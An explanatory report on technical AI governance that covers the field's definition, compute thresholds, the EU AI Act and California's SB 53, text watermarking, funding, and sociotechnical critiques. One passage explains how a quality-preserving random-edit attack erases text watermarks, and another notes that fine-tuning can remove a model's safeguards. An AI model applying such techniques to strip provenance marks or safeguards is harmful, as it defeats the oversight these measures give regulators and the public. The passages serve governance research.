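# Technical AI governance at universities: joint research by policy centers and machine learning groups

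## What technical AI governance is and the terms it uses

Technical AI governance is technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Governance includes the laws, standards, contracts and institutions through which governments and companies steer how people build and use AI systems. For example, a law might place duties on any company that uses more than a certain amount of computation to train a model. Someone then has to work out how to count the computation and how an official could verify the company's figure. That takes people who understand the law and people who understand the models, who usually work in different departments at universities.

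The definition comes from *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), a survey released in July 2024 and published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2025. Researchers were already using the term "technical AI governance" somewhat loosely by the time the survey appeared. In a talk of the same title shortly before the release, Bucknall (2024) acknowledged that several definitions were possible and said the group had settled on this one.

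### Policy centers and machine learning groups

A policy center is a university unit of lawyers, political scientists or policy researchers that studies and advises on rules for AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is one. Their staff know how laws are made, which agencies can demand documents, and what courts are likely to accept as evidence. They write reports, law review articles, comments on draft rules and briefings for officials, but they usually lack the means to test technical claims. If a company says its new model cannot help a novice build a weapon, a center without engineers has to take the company's word or find someone who can check.

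A machine learning (ML) group is a university research group, usually in computer science, that builds or tests AI models. Its members write code, run experiments, publish at conferences, and release datasets, software and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers). They can find out whether a safeguard breaks, but they are often less sure which measurements a regulator needs or is legally allowed to ask for. Reuel and colleagues list academics' lack of computing power and of access to the leading companies' models among the open problems in technical AI governance.

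Policymakers and technical experts often need to go back and forth, because neither group can give the other a finished answer. Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, gives the example of officials who want a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model's developer. Technical experts propose several ways of counting computation. Each covers a different set of models, so the choice goes back to the policymakers, who may only then realize that they wanted to cover just a handful. The experts then have to revise the method. Bucknall thinks this exchange is hard to set up, and that people too often see it as expertise flowing one way, into policy.

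### How a model works

Most of this work concerns large language models, which are programs that continue a piece of text. Such a model is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the adjustable numbers in it are its parameters. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. "Weights" means nearly the same thing, and in policy writing "the weights" usually refers to the file that holds all the numbers set in training. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough suitable chips can run the model. Two models with the same design can behave quite differently because their weights differ.

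Text enters the model as tokens, which are typically short words or pieces of longer ones. Training sets the model's weights, which start out random. The developer feeds in a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have made the token that actually came next more probable, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a model that can write, translate and program.

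Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, on far less data, to change its behavior. A developer may fine-tune a model on examples of helpful answers, and a hospital may fine-tune it again on medical notes. Because fine-tuning is cheap and can remove a model's safeguards, it often comes up in arguments about who should be responsible for what a model does.

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, without changing its weights. The model takes the user's text and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred rounds. Developers can get better answers from the same weights by using more computation during inference, for example by having the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies.

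Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, while FLOPS or FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. The totals are so large that laws write them as powers of ten. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers used from 2023 onwards, sustains very roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP, the figure in EU law, would take one chip about 800 years, or 10,000 chips about a month. The American rules use 10^26, ten times as much.

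An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, as Meta did with its Llama models. Anyone can download it, fine-tune it and run it where the developer cannot monitor it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Many researchers avoid calling these models "open source" because the training data and code often stay private. A closed model stays on machines that the developer controls, and outsiders use it through a website or an API, an interface through which other software sends requests. Black-box access means being able only to send requests and read the replies, while white-box access means being able to inspect and modify the weights.

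### Three services and a grid of problems

Reuel and colleagues name three ways technical work can help governance. First, it can identify where someone needs to intervene, for example by tracking how fast training compute is growing. Second, it can inform the choice between possible measures. Bucknall cites watermarking as a case that needed more technical input. Watermarking embeds a machine-readable signal in AI output so that software can later recognize it. Policymakers embraced the idea while engineers still did not know whether anyone could build a watermark that survives a deliberate attempt to remove it. Bucknall doubts that the purpose was ever clear for text, where rewording may be enough to remove the watermark. Third, technical work can enhance the options themselves by creating new means of enforcement or compliance, such as mechanisms on chips that would help an authority enforce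 a rule about their use.

The survey then arranges the field's open problems in a grid. One side lists six capacities, which are things a government, auditor or developer must be able to do. Assessment is the capacity to evaluate AI systems, including their effects on society. Access is the capacity to interact with systems and get information about them without compromising privacy too much. Verification is the capacity to check whether a claim about a system or its development is true, and it matters most when the person making the claim has a reason to distort it. Security protects models, data and hardware from theft and tampering. Operationalization turns principles and legal requirements into procedures that engineers can follow. Ecosystem monitoring tracks how AI development and its effects change over time.

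The other side lists four targets: the data for training and testing, the compute, the models and algorithms themselves, and deployment, which covers what happens once people use a system. Typical problems for four of the capacities look like this:

| | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessment** | Finding problematic material in training data | Telling what kind of job a group of chips is running | Making tests of models reliable and affordable | Measuring effects on users and society |
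| **Access** | Opening datasets to outsiders without exposing private information | Reducing the inequality in computing power | Letting third parties examine a model | Obtaining records of how people use a system |
| **Verification** | Checking what data a developer trained on | Checking where chips are and what they compute | Checking that a model has the properties its developer claims | Recognizing AI-generated content |
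| **Security** | Preventing extraction of training data | Making hardware that resists tampering | Preventing theft of the weights | Detecting attacks on a running system |

The problems in operationalization and ecosystem monitoring are harder to sort by target. They include turning a goal such as "adequate testing" into a requirement that a company can meet or fail, correcting a system after its release, forecasting what models will be able to do, and estimating their environmental impact.

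Verification applied to data means checking a developer's claims about what it used to train a model. For example, a developer may state that it trained a model only on licensed books, and a publisher or regulator may want to know whether this is true. It is hard to show that a particular book was in the training data, and harder to show that nothing else was, because the developer can always leave a file off the list. In one approach, the developer records the whole training run: the data in the order of use, the code, and copies of the weights at regular intervals. A verifier picks some of those intervals, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and checks that the new weights are close to the recorded ones. They seldom match exactly, because chips do not always add long series of numbers in the same order and the rounding differs, so the verifier must decide how much difference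 to accept. The developer must also show someone its data and code, which most companies guard as trade secrets.

The grid's cell for access to models covers how a third party can examine a closed model. A researcher with an ordinary API account can send prompts and read replies. Some tests also need the probabilities behind each token, permission to fine-tune, or a view of the model's internal calculations. Each of these makes the model easier to copy or misuse. One technical task is therefore to build a protected environment where an outsider can run the test and take away the result but not the weights. Bucknall raises a more basic difficulty, which is that testers need some way to confirm that the model answering them is the one they mean to test. This is a verification problem within an access problem, and the grid's cells overlap like this fairly often.

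Technical AI governance is closely related to two other fields. One is AI safety research, which uses many of the same methods, especially testing. Reuel and colleagues distinguish it from technical AI governance by purpose. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is AI safety work because it makes the system itself safer, while giving an inspector a way to confirm that the model refuses them is technical AI governance because it helps someone govern the system. A single experiment can serve both purposes.

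The other neighboring field, sociotechnical research, studies AI together with the people and institutions around it. Researchers might ask who is harmed when a hiring system makes mistakes, or what a benefits office does with a score its staff distrust. Reuel and colleagues concentrate on the technical parts of such problems. They present technical tools as one component of AI governance, meant to support social and political solutions, and warn against relying on the tools alone.

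### The laws

The European Union's 2024 AI Act bases most of its rules on the risk of a particular use. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of such a model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the model against attack. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and the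 Commission can also designate a model by decision. The Commission is reviewing the 10^25 figure.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the power to enforce them took effect a year later, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission's AI Office can now demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or ask it to withdraw the model from the market. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Amendments known as the AI Omnibus have postponed the Act's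 separate rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and in some cases August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

US President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required companies to report to the federal government on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and to share the results of certain safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but much of the research from 2023 and 2024 uses its reporting rule as the standard example of a compute threshold.

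In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first bill on the largest models, and then convened an expert working group to propose a framework (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than that (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). Most of its duties fall only on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that describes how they manage serious risks. The law also provides for reports of critical incidents and protects whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026)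 describes the underlying idea as letting companies design their own safeguards while giving public bodies the means to check what the companies say about them. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

SB 53 remains in force as of December 2026, and California is already building on it. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two newer state laws, one creating a voluntary system of state-approved auditors and the other a register of people who audit AI. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit. On 18 November, the Governor of California's office recommended going much further in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), with mandatory safety standards, compulsory independent testing and a state power to order a model's shutdown in an emergency. These are still proposals. The state's attorney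 general and a state senator introduced a bill for stricter rules in December, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026), while a federal Justice Department task force is targeting California's existing AI laws.

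## The case that AI governance is held back by missing technical tools

Nobody yet knows how to fully carry out several of the duties in these laws, or how to check compliance with them. A provider under the AI Act must assess systemic risks, but officials have no agreed way to tell whether the tests in an assessment would have caught a dangerous model. Many researchers in technical AI governance think this shortage of technical tools is what limits the law. The Berlin think tank interface, in *Technical infrastructure for AI oversight*, writes that "policies exist on paper" while regulators and AI companies often lack the technical means to implement them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Technical AI Governance* adds that decision-makers often know too little about the technology to judge which policy options would work best.

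The argument is that better technical tools change what a law can require. Regulators have to take a company's word that it has met a duty if nobody can check, and when nobody can yet fulfill a duty, legislators have to soften it or officials have to overlook it. A government cannot sensibly order independent audits, for example, until auditors have a test that measures the right property and a way to confirm that they are testing the model the public uses. On this view, an engineer who supplies both gives the legislature more choices, even if it then decides against audits.

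### Watermarking under the AI Act

The AI Act's rule on marking AI output is a good test of the argument because legislators wrote it before the tools existed. Article 50(2), as set out in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025), requires providers to mark outputs in a machine-readable format so that software can detect them as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Reuel and colleagues called the detection requirement "currently unrealizable" in their survey. Because the duty depends on what is technically feasible, a better watermark raises the standard every provider must meet without any change to the law.

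The EU AI Act calls for methods of marking AI-generated content that are reliable, interoperable, effective and robust, but someone has to define these terms technically before they can be applied to software. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) translates them into technical criteria and uses these to compare families of watermarks. The comparison leaves out interoperability because there was no empirical evidence about it.

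Google has used a watermarking method called SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that all new Claude models would use a version of it. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains how it works. For each token, the software draws several candidates from the model's probabilities. It uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a score that looks random. The software then compares the candidates in knockout rounds, with the higher score advancing each time. Readers see nothing unusual, but a detector with the same key can recompute the scores and find that their average is higher than chance would produce.

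A simplified version shows why some text is hard to mark. Suppose the software draws only two candidates, and the key gives each a score of 0 or 1 with equal chance. If the candidates differ, the winner scores 1 three times out of four, since it scores 0 only when both do. If both draws produce the same token, there is nothing to choose between and the score is 1 half the time, just as in unmarked text. Let *c* be the chance that the two draws coincide. The expected share of 1s in the marked text is then

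1/2 + (1 − *c*)/4.

In unmarked text of *n* tokens, the share averages 1/2, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*). If *c* is 0.5, as it might be for prose, the share rises to 0.625, and about 400 tokens are enough to put it five standard deviations above chance. If *c* is 0.95, as it might be for computer code, the share is only 0.5125, and reaching the same confidence takes about 40,000 tokens. The real system runs more rounds, which strengthens the signal, but it still depends on there being more than one plausible next token.

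Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under assumptions they consider natural, an attacker with limited computing power can erase any watermark without badly damaging the quality of the output. The attacker doesn't need the key, only a way to make small random changes and a way to judge whether the result is still good. Keeping only the changes that preserve quality gradually moves the text away from the original until the watermark is gone. The same attack removed the marks of several existing schemes with only minor loss of quality. "Robust" in the Act can therefore sensibly mean only that a mark survives a list of ordinary edits, which someone has to write, and not that it survives a determined opponent.

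The EU took this up in a voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. The law firm DLA Piper, in *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), reports that the drafters found no single technique that meets all four requirements. For most content they ask for two layers: digitally signed information attached to the file (metadata) and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only one layer. Because text watermarks are less reliable, especially in short passages, providers may restrict the text detector to verified experts. Standards for interoperable watermark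 detection do not exist yet, and signatories have until 2 February 2027 to implement a solution.

The code supports the argument fairly directly, since its drafters set a lower standard where the tools were weaker. About 190 organizations had signed the code by the end of July, and the European Commission has confirmed that they can rely on it to show compliance. The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. Breaking it can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

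The last step is to check what companies have deployed. After Anthropic's announcement, users complained that the watermark would spoil generated code and might secretly identify them, and Anthropic denied both. Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. The watermark affected prose no more than changing the random seed did. It lowered the correctness of code by three points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other, but the detector did little better than chance on code. For code, the loss of quality therefore seems a smaller concern than whether the watermark can be detected.

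These tests cover the published method, not Anthropic's own settings, which are private. Outsiders can confirm that Claude's text contains no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens, but no outside experiment would reveal whether the company uses one key for everybody or a different key for each customer. With separate keys, it could identify the source of a text by checking which key matches.

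The law requires a universal robustness that nobody can guarantee. In *Watermarking*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) replace it with a narrower claim that an inspector can check. They propose a certificate, issued before a system goes on the market, that states how robust its watermark is. Signed reports from the detector and regular recalibration after release would follow.

### The parallel with finance

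Reuel and colleagues compare their field to two kinds of technology in financial regulation: regulatory technology (RegTech), which helps firms comply with rules, and supervisory technology (SupTech), which helps officials enforce them. A bank needs software to look for signs of money laundering among millions of transfers, and its supervisor needs software to make sense of the reports it receives. These tools have made it routine to apply rules that would have been unworkable with paper files.

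The parallel with banking explains well why both companies and officials need tools, but it is a weaker guide to how those tools will develop. A bank transfer has an amount, a date and two accounts, and the bank and its supervisor agree on what these are. Nobody has a comparable unit for how dangerous a model is, so AI researchers often have to work out what to measure before they can automate checks.

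### How the view became a field

Some of the first work, in 2023, dealt with compute. Yonadav Shavit, for example, designed a way to monitor chips so that an inspector could check a developer's training runs. A 2024 survey led by Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, and Ben Bucknall at Oxford then brought such proposals together with work on audits, data and security. It had 33 authors from about two dozen organizations, including universities, think tanks and companies. Among them were Sanmi Koyejo and Mykel Kochenderfer, who run machine learning groups at Stanford, and Stephen Casper, then at MIT.

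In *How to Apply?*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative advises prospective doctoral students to read the survey before drafting a proposal. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses the same format. Its 29 authors include Casper and Robert Trager, who also co-wrote the earlier survey.

Bucknall, Soder and colleagues (2025) organized the first *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* on 19 July 2025 in Vancouver, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. Lisa Soder works at interface, and the other organizers included Reuel and Trager. The second workshop was in Seoul on 10 July 2026. The *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, a nonprofit research institute, lists six papers at that workshop from one of its teams. One examines the extent to which distributing training across many sites would undermine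 rules on compute, and another argues that states may lose the option of governing AI if they delay.

In their proposal for the *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei say the field "lacks a consistent, dedicated venue" for sharing research. A workshop at ICML has to compete for its place every year. Neu and Paquette (2026) report in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they accepted 44 of 247 proposals and decided case by case whether to let an earlier workshop return.

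Researchers have also met officials elsewhere. FAR.AI (2025), a nonprofit, reported that more than 150 researchers and policymakers came to its first conference on technical innovations for AI policy, held in Washington in May and June 2025. A workshop at EurIPS (2025), a European machine learning conference, had speakers from the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute. One of the AI Office's speakers, Carlos Mougan, had helped organize the Vancouver workshop. In Asia, the *2026 International Workshop on Technologies for AI Governance* (TAIG 2026, 2026) invited work on regulation, human oversight and the evaluation of models for a meeting in Hong Kong in late November. A volume of full papers is to follow.

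### The university groups

Oxford has the most developed arrangement. Trager, who studies international relations, and Maike Osborne, a machine learning researcher, direct its AI Governance Initiative. The initiative runs its *Technical AI Governance Programme* jointly with the Department of Engineering Science. The programme's doctoral students enroll in engineering or computer science and work on subjects such as compute oversight, model evaluation and ways to disclose information without exposing private data. *Fully funded 4 year doctoral studentship*, an advertisement from the publicly funded training center AIMS CDT, offered a place with a policy supervisor from the initiative.

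The initiative's Technical Safety and Governance Lab is in the engineering department. The lab's website lists two leaders, Trager and the AI safety researcher Fazl Barez, along with two research fellows, four graduate students and three research assistants. They study how neural networks work internally. According to Barez's University of Oxford profile, the aim is to turn such findings into oversight methods, for example by checking whether a model's written reasoning reflects the computation that produced its answer.

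Harvard's technical group is inside its policy school, the Harvard Kennedy School. By October 2026, the website of the school's Belfer Center had a page for a Technical AI Governance Research Lab under Casper and Reuel. The lab evaluates what AI systems can do, studies their effects and examines which governance measures work, according to the Belfer Center's *Technical AI Governance Research*. It also runs the AI Observatory, a public record of how people use AI. Stephen Casper is a computer scientist and an assistant professor of public policy, according to the school's profile.

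According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile of Peter Henderson, he holds a joint appointment at Princeton in computer science and the School of Public and International Affairs, and has both a law degree and a doctorate in computer science.

Comparable groups exist elsewhere, often under other names. Rijsbosch and colleagues at the Law and Tech Lab at Maastricht University in the Netherlands did a legal analysis of Article 50, tested 50 image generators, and published their software for detecting watermarks. Delbianco and Tohmé work in economics and mathematics in Bahía Blanca, Argentina.

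### Who pays for it

Much of the funding labeled "technical AI governance" comes from one philanthropic source. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) records a grant of £4,251,555 (about $5.4 million) over four years to create Oxford's technical program. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended the grant. Its *Request for proposals* lists technical AI governance first among the subjects it wants to fund and says first grants usually range from $200,000 to $2 million a year. The request excludes governance work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks.

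That condition probably affects which tools get built. Research on verifying large training runs meets it easily, but research on watermarks for chatbot text would be harder to justify. Public funders support some of the work that is left out. Three US government bodies, including the National Science Foundation, supported *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025). Even the Oxford lab still seeks donors on its website.

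### What the view concedes

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tools they discuss are speculative and may never work well, and that some could be used for surveillance, such as a text watermark with a separate key for each customer. They also say that AI governance would not be "solved" even if every problem on their list were resolved.

Evidence from image generators supports this last concession. Methods for marking images were already well developed in 2025, yet Rijsbosch and colleagues found adequate watermarking in only 38% of the 50 systems they tested, and adequate labeling of deepfakes in 8%. The legal duty had not yet taken effect, but a lack of tools hardly explains these low rates. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that providers often want to offer customers images that show no sign of being artificial.

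Text watermarks now face a similar difficulty. Nemecek and colleagues call for matched samples with and without the watermark, disclosure of its settings, accredited audits, a shared test protocol, and detectors that work across companies. Engineers can write the protocol and build the detectors. Anthropic could release the samples and settings now if it chose to, but the audits need an institution that does not yet exist.

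## The case that the hard part is social and institutional

Better engineering would not have persuaded image companies to label their deepfakes, and it will not create an accredited auditor for text watermarks. Many researchers in law and the social sciences think most problems in AI governance also can't be solved by better engineering. On their view, a government has to settle what counts as harm, who decides how much is acceptable, and whose complaints reach the people deciding. Engineers can inform those decisions but have no special authority to make them.

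This is the sociotechnical approach. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (Chen and Metcalf, 2024) notes that the term is increasingly common in policy documents. It comes from researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London, who studied British coal mines where new machinery had made the work more efficient but led to stoppages and absenteeism. The owners had overlooked how much the miners valued the small teams they had worked in. A modern equivalent would be a hospital alarm that predicts infections accurately in tests but saves nobody because the nurses have no time to respond to it.

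In a policy brief for the New York research institute Data & Society, Oduro and Kneese (2024) argue for bringing social scientists and humanities scholars into government work on AI. They say sociotechnical research can reveal discrimination and advance accountability in ways that purely technical evaluation cannot. They add that they do not mean to devalue technical work.

### How a measurement can hide a choice

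Suppose a welfare agency uses a model to flag claims for fraud investigation, and the law requires the model to be fair. An auditor compares two groups of 1,000 claimants. In group A, 200 people have committed fraud, and in group B, 100 have. In each group, the model catches 80% of the fraud and 80% of its flags are correct, so the groups match on both measures. But it flags 40 of the 800 honest people in group A (5%) and only 20 of the 900 in group B (2.2%), so an honest person in group A is more than twice as likely to face an investigation.

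This follows from arithmetic. Let *b* be the share of a group that has committed fraud, *t* the share of fraud that the model catches, and *p* the share of its flags that are correct. The share of honest people it flags is then

*b*/(1 − *b*) × *t* × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If *t* and *p* are the same for both groups, the group with more fraud must have the higher rate of false accusations. The only exceptions are a model that never flags an honest person and one that never catches a dishonest one. Retraining any other model can change which of the three measures differs between the groups, but at least one will always differ.

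Someone therefore has to decide which measure counts as "fair" under the law. If the standard audit software reports only the first two, its programmers have made that decision, and the agency may never learn that a decision was needed. The fraud figures may also reflect the agency's past choices about whom to investigate. If it used to investigate group A more heavily, it will have found a larger share of that group's fraud.

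### Who decides and who is heard

The same difficulty arises with larger risks. The UK has a well-equipped government institute for testing AI models, but *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that ministers are still working out how far rules should go and which risks to target. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has argued against legislating for the sake of it, partly because he thinks copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK. With better tests, ministers could learn how likely a model is to help with a cyberattack, but they would still have to decide whether to spend a year of parliamentary time on that risk or on automated hiring.

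Companies make many of these choices at present. An auditor with excellent tools could confirm that a developer had followed its own risk framework under California's SB 53, but the public would still have had no say in how much risk the framework allows. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September 2026 called "We Must Pace the Frontier", Hendrix (2026) responded with a newsletter titled *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*

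*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that technocratic risk management suits powerful firms and their technical experts but does too little to reduce harm. It recommends intervening in organizational processes and professional training as well as in datasets and models, which requires more than technical expertise.

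Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the "Human in the Loop"*, make a similar criticism of the popular requirement that a person oversee automated decisions. Adding a reviewer does not settle who holds power over the system or who is responsible for the harm it does. For example, a reviewer who has thirty seconds per case and needs a manager's permission to overrule the model would meet the requirement but have little control over the decision.

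Officials and researchers also identify somewhat different harms. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the risks in reports by US state AI committees with those in research on human-computer interaction, and finds that they only partly align. It recommends including more people in the process, using clearer terms and connecting research more closely to policy.

### Technical fixes written into law

Techno-solutionism is the belief that a social problem has a technical fix. Angel and boyd (2024), in *Techno-legal Solutionism*, accuse legislators of writing this belief into law. María Angel was a doctoral student in law at the University of Washington, and danah boyd is a researcher at Microsoft. Their example is the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in the US Congress. The version they studied would have given online platforms a "duty of care," requiring them to design their features with reasonable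 care to prevent and reduce harms to minors, including mental health problems and bullying.

The bill is based on the premise that the design of social media harms children and that a company facing legal liability will find a better design. Angel and boyd distinguish this from ordinary product safety law. If a car's brakes fail, engineers can find the faulty part and test a new one. But a child who is bullied online usually knows the bullies from school, and schools have been trying to stop bullying for generations. Under the bill's premise, a company could remedy such harms through better design.

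The political question was what a country should do about unhappy and bullied children. Possible answers include school counselors, health care and help for families, but these cost public money and legislators would have to defend them to voters. A duty of care replaces that question with the narrower one of whether a company took reasonable care over its design. In practice, it also leaves the company to decide what might distress a teenager. Both the news and a discussion among people recovering from an eating disorder can do that, so a cautious company may well hide them.

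*Nerd Harder* (2025), a later study of child safety laws, takes its title from the demand that engineers try harder. It finds the same reasoning "from California to Brussels". It argues that design features can influence what happens to children online but do not determine it. This seems right, and it means the charge of solutionism applies much better to laws that make a company's designers responsible for an outcome they only partly control than to a ban on strangers messaging a child's account. Such a ban concerns one feature, which a company can change and an inspector can check.

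In a related argument, Chen and Metcalf say that technical fixes for AI are necessary, but that relying on them narrows responsibility to the technical system and overlooks the organizations around it. Their one-page guide for policymakers, *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions* (2024), lists bureaucracy, labor practices, social conventions and power among the forces that determine how well a system performs. They want to add evaluations of how a system works in real use to technical audits. *Why AI Policy Needs a Sociotechnical Perspective* (Chen 2024) criticizes the US Senate's 2024 plan for AI policy on the same grounds.

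### The "Troubling translation" study

If social research matters this much, its findings have to reach the people who write the rules. *Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025), published in *Internet Policy Review*, questions the common advice that researchers should "translate" their work into plain language for policymakers. It examines two case studies of researchers and officials working together. Three of the four authors work at Data & Society, and the fourth, Erie Meyer, was at Georgetown University.

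One case is the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up to involve outside organizations in its work on AI safety, and which more than 280 joined. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, the consortium's tasks included doing interdisciplinary research and better understanding AI's effects on society, and NIST created five working groups for members.

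*Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) is a participant's account of how those groups formed. At the first workshop, in November 2023, NIST proposed a group on "Society and Technology". Oduro asked that every group also address civil society's concerns, because bias and discrimination affect the evaluation of models, attempts to break their safeguards, and synthetic content. NIST did not take up the request, and "Society and Technology" became "Safety & Security". Her request was clear and officials were free to decline it, and nothing in her account suggests that they misunderstood her.

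The AI Safety Institute still consulted outsiders. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) describes a September 2024 meeting where international experts gave the safety institute's leaders feedback. But in June 2025 the Trump administration turned the safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. The consortium survived, and NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium. In May 2026 NIST announced that the consortium would expand and said it expected work to "resume in earnest" that August.

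The other case is the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, a network of more than 500 scholars, practitioners and local, state and federal officials. According to Data & Society's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative*, members learn from one another, and the network matches officials with experts and helps them respond quickly to policy developments. It works with governors' offices, legislators and the staff of state attorneys general. The aim is to build trust, so that an official about to buy an AI system already knows whom to call. Meyer, a former chief technologist at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, says these relationships gave her access to top researchers she had never had in more than ten years of government and regulatory work.

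*Troubling translation* concludes that connecting research and policy requires building relationships and navigating the "uneven terrain" where academics, policymakers and practitioners meet, not just simplifying communication. The Federation of American Scientists' *Working with academics*, a guide for US agencies, notes that building these relationships is rarely part of the job description on either side.

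The study's recommendations concern channels that governments already have for bringing researchers into policymaking, which many academics may not know about. One is temporary assignment. *Governing by Assignment*, a law review article, describes how US agencies borrow outside experts to fill staff positions, lead offices or carry out particular projects, a practice it calls pervasive but neglected by scholars.

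The authors had ties to both cases. Oduro attended the workshop, Data & Society's policy team works closely with the Collaborative, and Meyer sits on its steering committee. These ties let them see things an outsider would miss, but also gave them a stake in the Collaborative looking good. Two American cases can show that clear communication is sometimes not enough, but not how often relationships succeed where it fails. The events of 2025 also suggest that a change of government can undo either communication or relationships.

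### The reply from the technical side

Technical researchers can answer that their tools are a means to an end, and that a right doesn't protect people if nobody can check whether it is being respected. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) calls for both research to supply the missing tools and more technical expertise within governing institutions.

The welfare example supports the reply. A right to fair treatment does little for a claimant unless someone can obtain the agency's decisions and calculate the error rates. Legislators can also see from the formula that they have a choice to make, which they might never have discovered by discussing fairness in general terms. Some critics want much the same things. *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) calls for more regulatory capacity, a comprehensive privacy law and mandatory access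 to data for researchers. Regulators and researchers would need technical tools to use that capacity and access well.

The reply works less well against Angel and boyd. A law may require something that engineers cannot do yet, or something that engineering could never deliver. One way to tell which is to imagine that the tool works perfectly. A perfect watermark detector would show whether a watermarked model wrote a given text, so watermark research can make that part of the AI Act enforceable. But even if a bullying detector found every cruel message, the children who wrote them would still be in the same classroom as their victim.

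Tools also don't give anyone a reason to use them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, says that the field had predicted some prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how to mitigate them. Market incentives alone were not enough to prevent them. This assessment comes from people who mostly work on the technical side, and it is good evidence that the shortage of tools is only part of the problem.

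The tools that exist also affect which rules seem practical. When funding favors monitoring giant training runs, rules on those runs become easier to enforce, while rules on welfare software remain hard to enforce. Even a tool that favors none of its users reflects a choice about what to build first. Governments also narrow the research. Oduro notes that the UK's AI Security Institute has said it will not focus on bias.

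### Where the two views part

The disagreement is easier to assess one question at a time. Someone might reasonably think that better tools matter most for verification and institutions matter most for access.

| Question | The case for better tools | The case that the problem is social or institutional |
|---|---|---|
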